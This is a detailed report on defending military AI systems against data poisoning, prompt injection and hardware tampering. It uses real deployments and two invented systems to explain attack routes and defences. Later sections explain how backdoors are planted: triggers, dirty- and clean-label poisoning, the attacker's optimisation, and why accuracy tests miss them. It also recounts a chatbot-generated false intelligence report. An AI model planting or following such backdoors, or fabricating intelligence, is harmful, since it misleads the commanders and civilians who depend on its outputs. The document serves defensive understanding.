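# Protecting military AI systems from data poisoning, prompt injection and hardware tampering

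## How a military AI system is built and used

A military AI system is a machine-learning model together with the data, software and computers that armed forces need to run it. Some summarise reports and draft paperwork, while others pick out vehicles in drone video or help staff choose targets. Attackers can try to make such a system fail, leak information or mislead its users through data poisoning, prompt injection or hardware tampering. Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data so that the model misbehaves. Prompt injection is input that makes a deployed language model follow an attacker's instructions. Hardware tampering is interference with the computers themselves, such as copying the contents of a memory chip or swapping a component before delivery.

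Ordinary software faces versions of these threats too, but a learned model is harder to defend because nobody wrote down its behaviour. An engineer can read a conventional program line by line and work out what it will do with a given input, but no one can read the very long list of numbers that makes up a model in that way. Much of the defence therefore depends on knowing where each piece came from and who has had access to it.

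### From raw data to a working model

Developers start by collecting examples. For an image recogniser, they gather photographs and video frames, and people (often contractors) draw a box around each object and add a label such as "truck", "fuel tanker" or "bus". A language model needs far more material, mostly web pages, books and computer code. Little of it needs labelling at first, because the model learns by predicting the next fragment of a passage, and each prediction can be checked against the passage itself.

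Training turns those examples into model weights, the numbers a model learns. The training program begins with random weights, runs an example through the model, and measures how far the output falls from the right answer. For every weight it then calculates the slope of that error, which is how much the error would rise if the weight were slightly larger, and takes a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

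The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice, the program averages the slope over a batch of examples before each step and repeats this many thousands of times.

The training program counts a poisoned example in that average just as it counts a correctly labelled one. Suppose someone takes a few dozen pictures of tankers that carry an unusual mark and labels them as buses. The program will reduce the error on those pictures too, and the finished model may classify any tanker with the mark as a bus while doing well on every ordinary test. This is called a backdoor, a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. An attacker may need little material, since researchers at Anthropic and their partners planted a backdoor in language models with only 250 documents.

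Training produces a file of the model's weights. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone who obtains the file has the model, and editing the weights in it changes the model.

Few military organisations train a large language model from scratch. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that roughly 80,000 people in the US Department of Defense ("the Pentagon" here, though it has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. They largely used what a senior official called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force's research laboratory and elsewhere. The official contrasted these with the commercial models that 1.7 million Pentagon personnel have since used. A buyer can adapt a commercial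 model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing weights, so the buyer inherits whatever the original developer's data put there, usually without being able to inspect that data.

Retrieval is a cheaper way to give a model local knowledge: when someone asks a question, a program fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. Typically the program cuts the documents into passages, converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The model's weights don't change. In November 2026, MeriTalk, a trade outlet that covers government technology, described an Army chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star that helps recruiters with waivers and other rules by drawing on a curated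 knowledge base of approved procedures. Curation matters because a planted document can affect answers as soon as it enters the collection. That effect ends when someone removes the document, whereas the effect of poisoned training data stays in the weights until someone retrains or repairs the model.

Deployment means loading the weights into the memory of a computer that will answer real requests. The computer may be a rack of specialised chips in a data centre or a board the size of a playing card inside a vehicle. Engineers can then connect the model to tools, which makes it an agent, a model that can take actions such as sending messages, searching and running code as well as answer. The model still only produces text, but surrounding software detects requests written in an agreed format, such as one to send a message to a given address, and carries them out. That software and its permissions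 therefore determine which actions are possible, and a defender can restrict them without changing the model.

A military AI system receives new weights, documents, tools and chip firmware throughout its life. Each update raises again the question of whether the system is secure, even if someone settled that question at the first installation.

### Where the attacks enter

Security engineers classify harm by whether it damages confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (correctness) or availability. The *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security requirements guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) for companies that sell cloud services to the Pentagon, uses the same division. It reserves its most severe category for weaknesses that, if exploited, lead directly and immediately to a loss of any of the three.

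| Stage | How an attacker gets in | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling | Data poisoning: planted examples, false labels | Correctness |
| Training and fine-tuning | Data poisoning through outside datasets or an already corrupted base model; tampering with the training machines | Correctness; secrecy of the data and weights |
| Retrieval | Prompt injection hidden in a document | Correctness; secrecy, if the model can pass on what it has seen |
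| Deployment | Hardware tampering: copied, altered or erased weights | Secrecy, correctness and availability |
| Connection to tools | Prompt injection that ends in an action | Secrecy, correctness and availability |
| Updates | Poisoned new data; a substituted file; altered low-level code | Mostly correctness and availability |

Some of these categories overlap. A heavily poisoned model may be unusable, which is a loss of availability, and a backdoor in an agent could make it leak secrets. The retrieval row also covers two different attacks. Planting instructions in material the model reads, such as a document or an email, is indirect prompt injection. Planting a document that only gives a false location for an enemy battalion is the kind of deception intelligence staffs have always faced, and a defence that looks for hidden instructions will not detect it.

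Prompt injection also requires a model that can take instructions. An image recogniser that outputs only boxes and labels has no instructions to override. An enemy can still fool it with paint, decoys or a planted trigger, but these attacks target its perception and require different defences.

### Hashes, signatures and encryption

Several of the attacks in the table depend on changing a file without anyone noticing. The basic protection is a hash, a short value that a standard formula computes from the whole contents of a file. For a text file containing only the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the widely used formula SHA-256 gives a 64-character value that begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the end of the text gives a completely different value, which begins ef537f25. A computer that expected the first value and calculates the second rejects the file. The check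 works just as well on 14 gigabytes of weights, where changing a single bit also gives a completely different hash. No one has publicly shown a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 value.

A hash helps only if the expected value is trustworthy. An attacker who can replace a file on a server can often replace the hash listed next to it. To address this, the supplier can create a digital signature by signing the hash with a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. In secure boot, a machine makes this check every time it starts. A series of signed records from the first dataset to the installed file gives provenance, a verifiable history of where data or a model came from and who has changed it.

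Neither check tests how the model behaves. If someone poisons the training data before the developer signs the finished weights, the signature will still verify, because the file is the one the developer meant to ship. Signatures can only reveal changes made after signing, and an attacker who steals the private key can sign altered weights so that they verify too.

Encryption mainly keeps data secret, by scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encrypting data at rest, meaning data stored on a disk or memory chip, protects a model's weights if the drive is stolen, provided that the key was not on the drive too. Encrypting data in transit, meaning data moving over a cable or radio link, stops an eavesdropper from reading it. Scrambling alone does not guarantee that alterations will be detected, so many modern schemes also attach a check value that exposes them.

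Data is harder to protect while it is in use. An ordinary processor has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, so readable weights, questions and answers sit in memory while the model runs. An administrator with enough privileges, or an intruder who has gained them, could copy this data. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), areas that the processor closes off from the operating system and its administrators, are an attempt to prevent this.

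### What is in use in 2026

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose platform for generative AI, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. By then more than 1.7 million people out of a workforce of over 3 million had used the platform, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. About half a million use it "pretty much every day", an official told the conference that Harper covered on 22 September.

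The figure of 1.7 million total users does not quite match other reports. A day later, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke of up to 2 million people a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a slightly higher number. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, so one of the numbers is out of date or counts something other than people. The 1.7 million figure is safer because it appeared in a written announcement and a second official repeated it. None of these figures measures how well the platform resists attack.

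Personnel use GenAI.mil mostly for office work. ChatGPT Mil provides chat, file handling, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the assistant that users set up for particular jobs), and Grok for Government adds reusable "playbooks". Executive Gov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* suggests that logisticians could use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply updates and draft transport requirements. An error in a transport requirement can leave a unit without fuel, and a corrupted playbook would affect everyone who reuses it. Personnel had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents by the spring of 2026.

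Most public experiments on poisoning and prompt injection use civilian models. The Pentagon now runs closely related commercial models, so the results are more useful to its defenders than they would have been for the in-house models of a few years ago. However, the military versions have different users, documents and network connections, and any of these can change the outcome of an attack.

Anthropic's Claude is missing from the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal because the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after a dispute over contract terms on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the designation was "illegal and baseless". The label could mislead someone assessing supply chains, because it was not a technical finding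 that the model had been poisoned or altered.

Both of the new assistants are accredited at Impact Level 5. Impact Levels grade cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. Under DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, Level 2 covers information approved for public release, and Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which law or policy keeps from general circulation. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information as well as unclassified national security systems, such as those that support military command or intelligence. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. A staff officer may therefore put a sensitive but unclassified supply plan into ChatGPT Mil, but not a Secret one.

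Accreditation happens in two steps. The Pentagon first gives the cloud service a provisional authorisation, and then an official acting for the organisation that wants to use it must accept the risk for that particular use. DISA applies the requirements to every company involved, so if one company's application runs on a second company's servers in a third company's data centre, all three must comply. The guide also states that it does not guarantee that following every setting will make a system completely secure. An Impact Level is a judgement about hosting and handling, so a rating of 5 does not show whether anyone has checked the model's training data or tried to hijack the model with a planted email.

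Limiting a model's inputs does not fully control its outputs. In MeriTalk, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a hypothetical model with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment information, each properly protected. If someone asked the model which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days, it could combine these sources into an assessment of weaknesses that no single document contained. Broadcom sells security products, but Lee's point holds regardless, and it will matter more as the platform grows. The Pentagon also plans to put frontier models on its Secret and Top Secret networks. Those networks are separate, so each will need its own installation and update route.

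The Maven Smart System is used much closer to combat. The government owns it and the company Palantir develops it. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, cites officials as saying that the system handles about 6 million pages of text a day, and that the US military used it to identify more than 2,000 distinct targets that it bombed in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, against Iran. Those figures equal about 70 pages a second and one target roughly every three minutes. Because many people work in parallel, the target rate doesn't show how long anyone had to consider a target. But no human staff could check 70 pages a second for planted text, so any screening at that volume has to be largely automatic.

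Maven's use is also growing. It had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). From 1 October, a new licence opened it to commands throughout the Marine Corps. Before that, only certain units had it, and only on the Secret network. The Marines now file situation reports through a Maven application instead of manually. Each added user or feed is another way for bad data to enter. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that when militaries depend on AI to analyse large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy in its own right.

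The Pentagon's data office works across 800 data sources, and the Defense Logistics Agency wants to replace many systems with a single authoritative source, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). A single source is easier to guard and audit than dozens, but it is also the one an attacker would most like to alter, and there would be no second copy to check it against.

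Maven also uses image recognition. It takes in object detections from drone video, according to a description relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Forces on both sides of the war in Ukraine have flown drones with a small recognition model on board, so they can keep tracking a target after jamming cuts their radio link. These models are much harder to secure than one in a guarded data centre, because the drone carries the model's weights into territory where the enemy may capture them.

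### Two invented systems

From here on, this report uses two hypothetical systems as examples, because published accounts of real deployments leave out most of what a defender would need to know. Neither represents a particular product.

**System A** is an assistant at a military headquarters. It is a commercial language model that was fine-tuned on past staff documents and runs on servers in a guarded building. It reads incoming reports from the headquarters' own units, allied forces and public sources, retrieves older reports that seem relevant, and writes summaries for the staff. It can also send messages to other units in the headquarters' name. It has no connection to weapons. The nearest real parallel is a more modest tool, the "Spot Report Agent" that a Pentagon team built for the 2026 World Cup. Its developers say it cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

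Stealing System A's hardware would be difficult, but getting text to its model is easy because the model processes text written by other people. Anyone who can write a report, or a public post that ends up in one, can do this without breaking into anything. The system's ability to send messages makes a successful injection more dangerous, since it could disclose a report or issue a false message that looks genuine to its recipient.

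**System B** is an image recogniser on a small reconnaissance drone. It marks vehicles in the camera's view and works without a radio link. Its weights are stored in a memory chip on board, and technicians load new versions by cable between flights. It does not read text, so prompt injection does not apply, but it is vulnerable to poisoned training images and to capture. If the drone comes down intact in enemy territory, specialists can spend weeks copying the weights and testing which shapes and colours the model gets wrong. Encrypting the chip gives only limited protection, because the drone has to start without anyone typing in a key and must therefore carry the means of unlocking its own weights.

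## Who could attack, and through which part of the system

The first step in securing a system is to list everyone who can write to it or touch it. Writing includes supplying anything the model receives, in training or in use, so the list will include people who have never had an account on the system. Touching includes handling a spare part or the cable that loads an update.

A defender can build a list of possible attackers by working backwards from the model. A sentence in a summary from System A, the headquarters assistant, may rest on a report from an allied brigade, which copied a figure from a news site, which took it from an anonymous social media account. The owner of that account can therefore influence what the model reads. For System B, the drone's image recogniser, the defender can work back from the memory chip to the technician with the cable, then to the server that stores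 updates, the developers, and the people who drew boxes around vehicles in the training pictures. The list should name roles as well as individuals, because an attacker can steal a trustworthy person's password.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists criminals, business competitors, insiders and people with few resources as plausible poisoners alongside states. They often don't have to break into anything, because leaving corrupted material where a future system is likely to collect it may be enough. Because a defender can control attackers' access but may never learn their nationality, the table below sorts them by access.

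| Attacker | System | Access needed | Likely aim | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | A | A page or post that the assistant reads, or that enters the base model's training data | Get a false claim or an instruction into a summary | A claim that traces back to one site, or to sites that copy each other |
| Web publisher | B | Control of a web address that supplies training pictures | Make the recogniser unreliable | A picture whose hash differs from the one on record |
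| Data labeller | B | An ordinary account on the labelling tool | Make the recogniser miss or misname one kind of vehicle | Labels that disagree with a second person's labels for the same pictures |
| Sender of a document | A | Any channel that the assistant reads | Make the assistant disclose a report or send a false one | An outgoing message that no staff member asked for |
| Model supplier, or an intruder in its network | A and B | Training and updates | Add hidden behaviour, or restrict or withdraw the model | Changed answers to a fixed set of test inputs |
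| Insider | A and B | A valid account with rights to documents, weights or settings | Steal the model or quietly alter it | A change with no matching work order |
| Maintenance worker | A and B | Servers and spare parts (A); the update cable (B) | Swap a component or load altered weights | A broken seal, or weights whose hash does not match the approved version |
| Captor | B | One drone that comes down intact | Copy the weights and learn what the model misses | The loss of the drone, and later, enemy vehicles that it fails to mark |

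Some of these signs are weak. A labeller who misnames only tankers with an unusual mark will agree with colleagues on almost every other picture, so a spot check of a few hundred images could easily miss the problem. The web publisher can reach System B because some public image collections are lists of web addresses from which each new user downloads the pictures. Someone who takes over an abandoned address can decide which picture the next user gets. A developer who recorded a hash of each original picture will catch the substitution, but one downloading the collection for the first time can do so only if the publisher supplied hashes.

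Data labellers may also be AI models. Vals, a San Francisco startup that evaluates AI, tested whether leading commercial models would mark targets in drone and satellite images, according to 24tv.ua's *Це доступно кожному*, a Ukrainian news summary. Some images showed an Iranian school next to a military complex. The United States struck the school in February 2026, and more than 150 civilians died. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of ordinary trials. Vals considers such models more dangerous as mass labellers of battlefield footage than as live targeting aids, because delays and limited onboard computing power make live use difficult. Developers could use the labelled footage to train autonomous targeting systems.

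Vals tested commercial models, not the versions that companies supply to armed forces. Still, if a contractor used a similar model to label System B's training pictures, errors like this could enter the drone's weights without any attacker. Running the same model again would be a poor check because it would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

For System A, the defender should start with the people who send documents, since they can reach the system most easily. For System B, the defender should start with labellers and maintenance workers. The defender should also assume that the enemy will eventually capture a drone, and plan for the weights to become known.

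### The Pravda network

The best-known state-linked example is the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts. Hershkovitz links the network to Russia and describes how it has placed manipulated content in open sources of knowledge, including several language editions of Wikipedia.

ExecutiveGov summarises research on the network's effects in a notice for a defence conference. A study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda. Follow-up work by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network.

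The dispute is over how the material gets into the chatbots' answers. One account is that developers collected it along with the rest of the web and trained the models on it, which would be data poisoning on a very large scale. The opposing account is that the chatbots found it by searching the web while they answered, and relied on it because few other sites covered the subject. For example, an invented incident in a small town may be mentioned only on the pages where it was invented. Hershkovitz writes that the content may enter through either training data or retrieval.

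The Atlantic Council finding fits the second account at least as well as the first. A chatbot that cites a page has usually just fetched it, so a citation shows that the network's material reaches users but is weak evidence of what the model learned in training. A better test would be to ask the same model the same questions with search switched off. If the false claims disappeared, they probably came from search; if they persisted, the model probably learned them in training, though possibly from other sites that repeated the same story.

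A defender needs to know which account is right because the remedies differ. An administrator can block a list of websites in an afternoon and can require a second, independent source before a claim enters a summary, but neither step removes anything from a model's weights. On a classified network with no link to the public web, attackers can't use live search, but they can still use training data if the network runs a commercial model.

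System A would be exposed even if the Pravda network had never changed the model's weights. Headquarters staff often ask about places and events that few reliable sources cover, such as damage to a minor bridge or the movements of a small unit, and a handful of planted pages could dominate the results. A human check may not help much because, as Hershkovitz points out, analysts and AI systems now draw on many of the same sources. An analyst who looks up a doubtful claim on Wikipedia may find the same text that misled the model.

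Armed forces have little public evidence about attacks on systems like their own. Hershkovitz's memorandum presents four main cases:

- In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay rapidly changed its behaviour by talking to it.
- In 2023, work on Wikipedia and LAION (a large collection of images and captions) demonstrated that small changes to widely copied sources could enter training data.
- The Pravda network is the third case.
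- In a 2018 research study, small changes to medical data misdirected a model that set doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug.

None of them concerns a military system in service. They make the routes in the table credible but don't show how often anyone uses those routes against armed forces. A military that discovered a poisoned model would have a strong reason to keep quiet, since announcing it would let the attacker know the method had worked.

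### Poisoning as a weapon

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, an American military lawyer, argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the data that rivals such as China and Russia use to train their military models. The institute is at West Point, the US Army's academy, but Conti was giving his own view. An enemy drone trained on such data might misidentify American vehicles. Conti expects poisoning to be cheap to carry out and expensive to detect and repair. He also sees value in making enemy commanders distrust their targeting software, since they may then go back to slower human methods.

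Conti would run these operations under Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action, meaning attempts to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president has to approve each operation in a formal finding, and Congress has to be notified.

In November 2026, Bresnick and Probasco warned that a service trying only to fool an opponent's targeting system could end up causing economic losses, civilian harm and possibly escalation. Their concern is greater now because AI tools for commanders tend to become more useful as they take in more data, which encourages armed forces to mix their own intelligence with commercial and public material.

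The disagreement is largely about whether the poisoner can control where the poison takes effect. Conti proposes designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. This is plausible if the poison goes into a closed collection of images that only one drone programme uses, but much less plausible for public data. Bresnick and Probasco note that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. An American operation that tried to mislead Iran by poisoning the data behind those models would also mislead their other users, who could include Pentagon staff if the same developer supplies both.

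That also weakens Conti's claim about cost. Public data is cheap to poison, but the poison spreads to everyone who uses it. Poisoning a closed military dataset is easier to justify but harder to carry out, because it usually requires access to people or networks on the inside. Conti himself says that a compromised engineer would offer the greatest chance of success but would also be the most difficult and riskiest option.

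His argument about civilian harm has another weakness. When he discusses proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain, he accepts that a misfire could cause destruction and says planners should design triggers to avoid it. But he later lists misfires among the strategic benefits, because an enemy may go on using a damaged system. A missile that misses an American vehicle could hit civilians instead, and a recogniser that has learned to mistake military trucks for civilian ones could also mistake civilian trucks for military ones.

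Lawyers could raise several objections:

- **Timing.** Conti treats the law of armed conflict as guidance for peacetime operations, and not as binding law. However, poison planted in peacetime may take effect in a war, when that law does bind. By then the poisoner may have no way to withdraw it.
- **Distinction.** The law requires armed forces to direct attacks at military targets. Lawyers disagree about whether corrupting data is an "attack" at all, but an operation that spoils a dataset used by hospitals or relief agencies would be hard to defend under any reading of the rule.
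- **Authority.** The Pentagon manual that Conti relies on does not define specific cyber techniques, so he has to infer that it permits poisoning. He also justifies the practice as "preparation of the environment", a concept from military special operations. The covert-action statute excludes traditional military activities, and an operation of that kind might fall under different rules with different oversight.
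- **Other countries' law.** Approval by the president and notice to Congress settle the matter only inside the United States. They don't give permission to tamper with a server in a third country.

Conti concedes that an adversary whose poisoned weapon killed civilians could blame the United States, and that poisoning could erode trust in AI worldwide. He also expects rivals to respond with poisoning of their own, and considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. On balance, Bresnick and Probasco have the stronger case on public or shared data. A narrow operation against a closed military dataset is easier to justify, though it would still depend on a trigger working in combat exactly as designed.

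Conti's proposal shows where a hostile intelligence service would look for access, so it is useful to defenders whether or not they agree with it. He names engineers, foreign laboratories, universities, procurement contractors and stores of training data. A military should expect hostile services to take the same interest in its own equivalents.

### The Chinese ship

An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how much damage a false assessment can do. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had produced the claim by mistake. CNN broke the story on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Its sources did not attribute the mistake to an attack, and the published accounts mention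 no data tampering.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes an incident that CNN reported. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation.

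CNN relied on four anonymous sources. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Bresnick and Probasco describe the suspected cargo as bound for Iran, but CNN did not give that detail, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The classified material suggests a government system, though that is only an inference.

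The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Readers are likely to have some doubt about a chatbot's answer in a chat window, but they had less reason to ask where the same claim came from once it was laid out like an official report. An attacker who planted a false manifest could hope for the same result without using a backdoor or a hidden instruction.

System A would make this easier, because a mistaken claim could pass from a summary into an outgoing message without an analyst seeing it. Each claim in its summaries should link to the original source and be labeled as written by a model. The officials who stopped the boarding had to find such information themselves while aircraft were already on the way. Experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* warned that the US government has no single set of standards for verifying what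 these tools produce.

### The supplier can write to the system too

The company that built the model belongs on the list of possible attackers because of its access, whatever its intentions. It chose the training data and produced the weights, and it often delivers the updates too. A foreign intelligence service that broke into its network or recruited one of its engineers could reach every customer at once.

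The Pentagon's publicized dispute with Anthropic, an AI supplier, was reportedly about permitted uses of its technology. According to 24tv.ua, Anthropic set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon claimed the right to use the technology for any lawful military purpose. The outlet also reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI have current Pentagon contracts and Anthropic does not. The reported positions do not settle whether a supplier could change a model already in service.

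Whether a supplier can change a model already in use depends mostly on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can replace it between one question and the next. System A runs in a guarded military building, so the headquarters' administrators decide whether to install a new version from the supplier, provided that the supplier's engineers have no remote maintenance account. On an isolated network, somebody has to carry the new file in. Even then, the supplier can change the model through an update, because the customer will eventually want the next version.

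Suppliers also change how their models behave for good reasons. After the Vals tests, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were developing further safeguards against misuse, but 24tv.ua notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether these will apply to military users. A safeguard that stops a civilian from picking out targets could also stop a staff officer from analysing drone footage in the middle of an operation, causing an unintended loss of availability.

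Before signing a contract, a headquarters should find out who can change the model's weights, filters and standing instructions, and whether it may keep an older version running. It can check the hash of any weights stored on its own machines. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the headquarters has no file to check, so it should ask the model the same test questions every day and investigate when the answers change.

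## How poisoned training data changes a model

Training reduces a model's error on its examples by using any feature that helps predict their labels, whether those labels are true or false. Suppose System B's training set includes 40 of the marked tankers from the earlier example, each labelled "bus". The mark predicts that label perfectly, while the vehicle's shape does not help because thousands of similar shapes are labelled "tanker". According to *DeBackdoor* (2025), a study of how to detect such attacks, the model learns the trigger, in this case the mark, as a strong feature of the attacker's label.

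The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a simple recogniser that adds up weighted evidence for "bus" and turns the total into a probability. For each picture, the slope of the error for one weight is:

slope = (predicted probability of "bus" − labelled value) × strength of the feature

The labelled value is 1 if the label says "bus" and 0 if it doesn't. Clean pictures don't contain the mark, so the strength of that feature and the slope are both 0. Adding a million clean pictures wouldn't change the weight on the mark. In a poisoned picture, the strength is 1. If the recogniser initially gives the tanker a 2% chance of being a bus, the slope is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98, and the training program raises the weight. It raises the weight again on every pass through the data, until the mark outweighs the tanker's shape.

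In a deep network, each weight is used for many features, so correctly labelled pictures can disturb a backdoor, though often only slightly. But if the 40 mislabelled tankers carry no mark, the false labels make almost no difference, because thousands of correctly labelled tankers pull the same weights the other way.

### What a poisoner may want

An attacker who only wants to make System B less accurate can corrupt labels at random. This requires corrupting a sizeable share of the data, and a developer who tests the model will probably notice the drop in accuracy. The developer may not identify the cause, though, because tired labellers also make random mistakes.

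Other attackers want the model to fail on chosen inputs and work normally on the rest. For example, they might want System A to play down every report about one border crossing. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) notes that such an attacker doesn't have to alter anything once the model is in use, because the subject itself sets off the bad behaviour. The attack's weakness is that ordinary users will run into it, and a staff officer who knows the crossing well may see that the summaries are wrong.

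A backdoor avoids that problem because the attacker decides when the trigger appears. The model can work well for months and then fail on the day of an offensive. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the attacker wants the model to perform as expected on normal inputs and the attack to succeed at a high rate when the trigger is present.

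### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

Those two goals need separate measurements:

clean accuracy = correct answers on ordinary test inputs ÷ all ordinary test inputs

attack success rate = triggered inputs that get the attacker's label ÷ all triggered inputs

The second count leaves out inputs that already belonged to the attacker's class. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured both counts on small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 pictures and tested them on 2,000. One attack gave random wrong labels to some of the training pictures. The other added a small visible mark to some pictures and relabelled those to a single class. With 5% of the digit pictures poisoned, the results were as follows.

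| Classifier | Accuracy, no poisoning | Accuracy, random wrong labels | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 81.25% | 83.30% | 99.61% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.80% | 100% |

Two of the classifiers got one more picture in 2,000 right with the backdoor than without it. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the models trained on random wrong labels before the ones with a backdoor. The random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, lost little accuracy even when Khan and Abusager corrupted 20% of the labels, yet the backdoor worked on every triggered digit. A model that tolerates wrong labels therefore can't be assumed to resist backdoors.

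The accuracy test misses the backdoor because the test set doesn't contain the trigger. If 2 pictures in a test set of 10,000 contained it, and the model got both wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.02 percentage points. Measuring accuracy on the training data doesn't reveal the backdoor either. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) explains that a backdoored model also has a low error on the corrupted training set, because it has learned the false labels along with the true ones.

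Khan and Abusager used tiny images and simple classifiers, and they poisoned 5% of the training data, which is far more than most outsiders could plant. Their percentages therefore don't transfer to a drone, but the reason for the gap still applies. A tester has to know or find the trigger to measure the attack success rate, and a real attacker won't reveal it.

### The attacker's problem as an optimisation

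A poisoner can't set the model's weights directly. The poisoner picks examples, and the developer's training run then picks the weights. This makes the attack an optimisation with two levels:

choose P to minimise A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises E(D + P, θ), and P has at most k examples

Here D is the honest data, P is the poison, θ stands for the model's weights and E is the training error. A measures how far the finished model falls short of what the attacker wants. In words, the attacker looks for a small set of examples such that a developer who trains the model in good faith, on honest and poisoned data together, ends up with the weights that serve the attacker best. For a backdoor, A has two parts:

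A(θ) = error on triggered inputs, scored against the attacker's labels + λ × error on ordinary inputs, scored against the true labels

The number λ is the weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. For sabotage, A falls as the model's ordinary accuracy falls, and for an attack on one chosen picture, A is the error on that picture alone.

Attackers can rarely solve this exactly, because they would have to train a whole model to score each candidate set of poison. Some train a smaller stand-in model and hope the poison also works on the real one. Others skip the calculation, as Khan and Abusager did, and use a pattern so easy to learn that almost any training run will pick it up. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a fixed trigger that needs neither a stand-in model nor access to the data, and reports that it outperformed earlier attacks of its kind. Keeping System B's architecture secret therefore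 gives its developers little protection.

### Wrong labels and correct labels

The tanker labelled "bus" is an example of a wrong-label attack, which researchers call "dirty-label". Anyone who looks at the picture can see the mistake, which is a weakness for the attacker.

In a "clean-label" attack, every picture is labeled correctly. One version alters pictures of real buses too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change their features, the intermediate numbers the network computes from a picture and uses to classify it. The altered pictures' features are close to those of a tanker carrying the mark. *Megatron* (2024) describes such poisoned samples, which resemble one class in their pixels and another in their features. During training, the model learns to associate these features with the label "bus", so it can later misclassify a marked tanker as a bus.

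This means that someone who supplies pictures, such as the owner of a website or a seller of satellite images, can mount the attack without controlling the labels. The supplier alters the pictures, which a labeller can't do, and honest labellers then label them as usual. A second labeller would catch many wrong labels but not this attack, because both labellers would agree.

Poisoning can still work when the labels are correct, though it is harder because the poison no longer contradicts the tanker's shape outright. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports tests in which attacks succeeded 86% to 94% of the time, with a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy.

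### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

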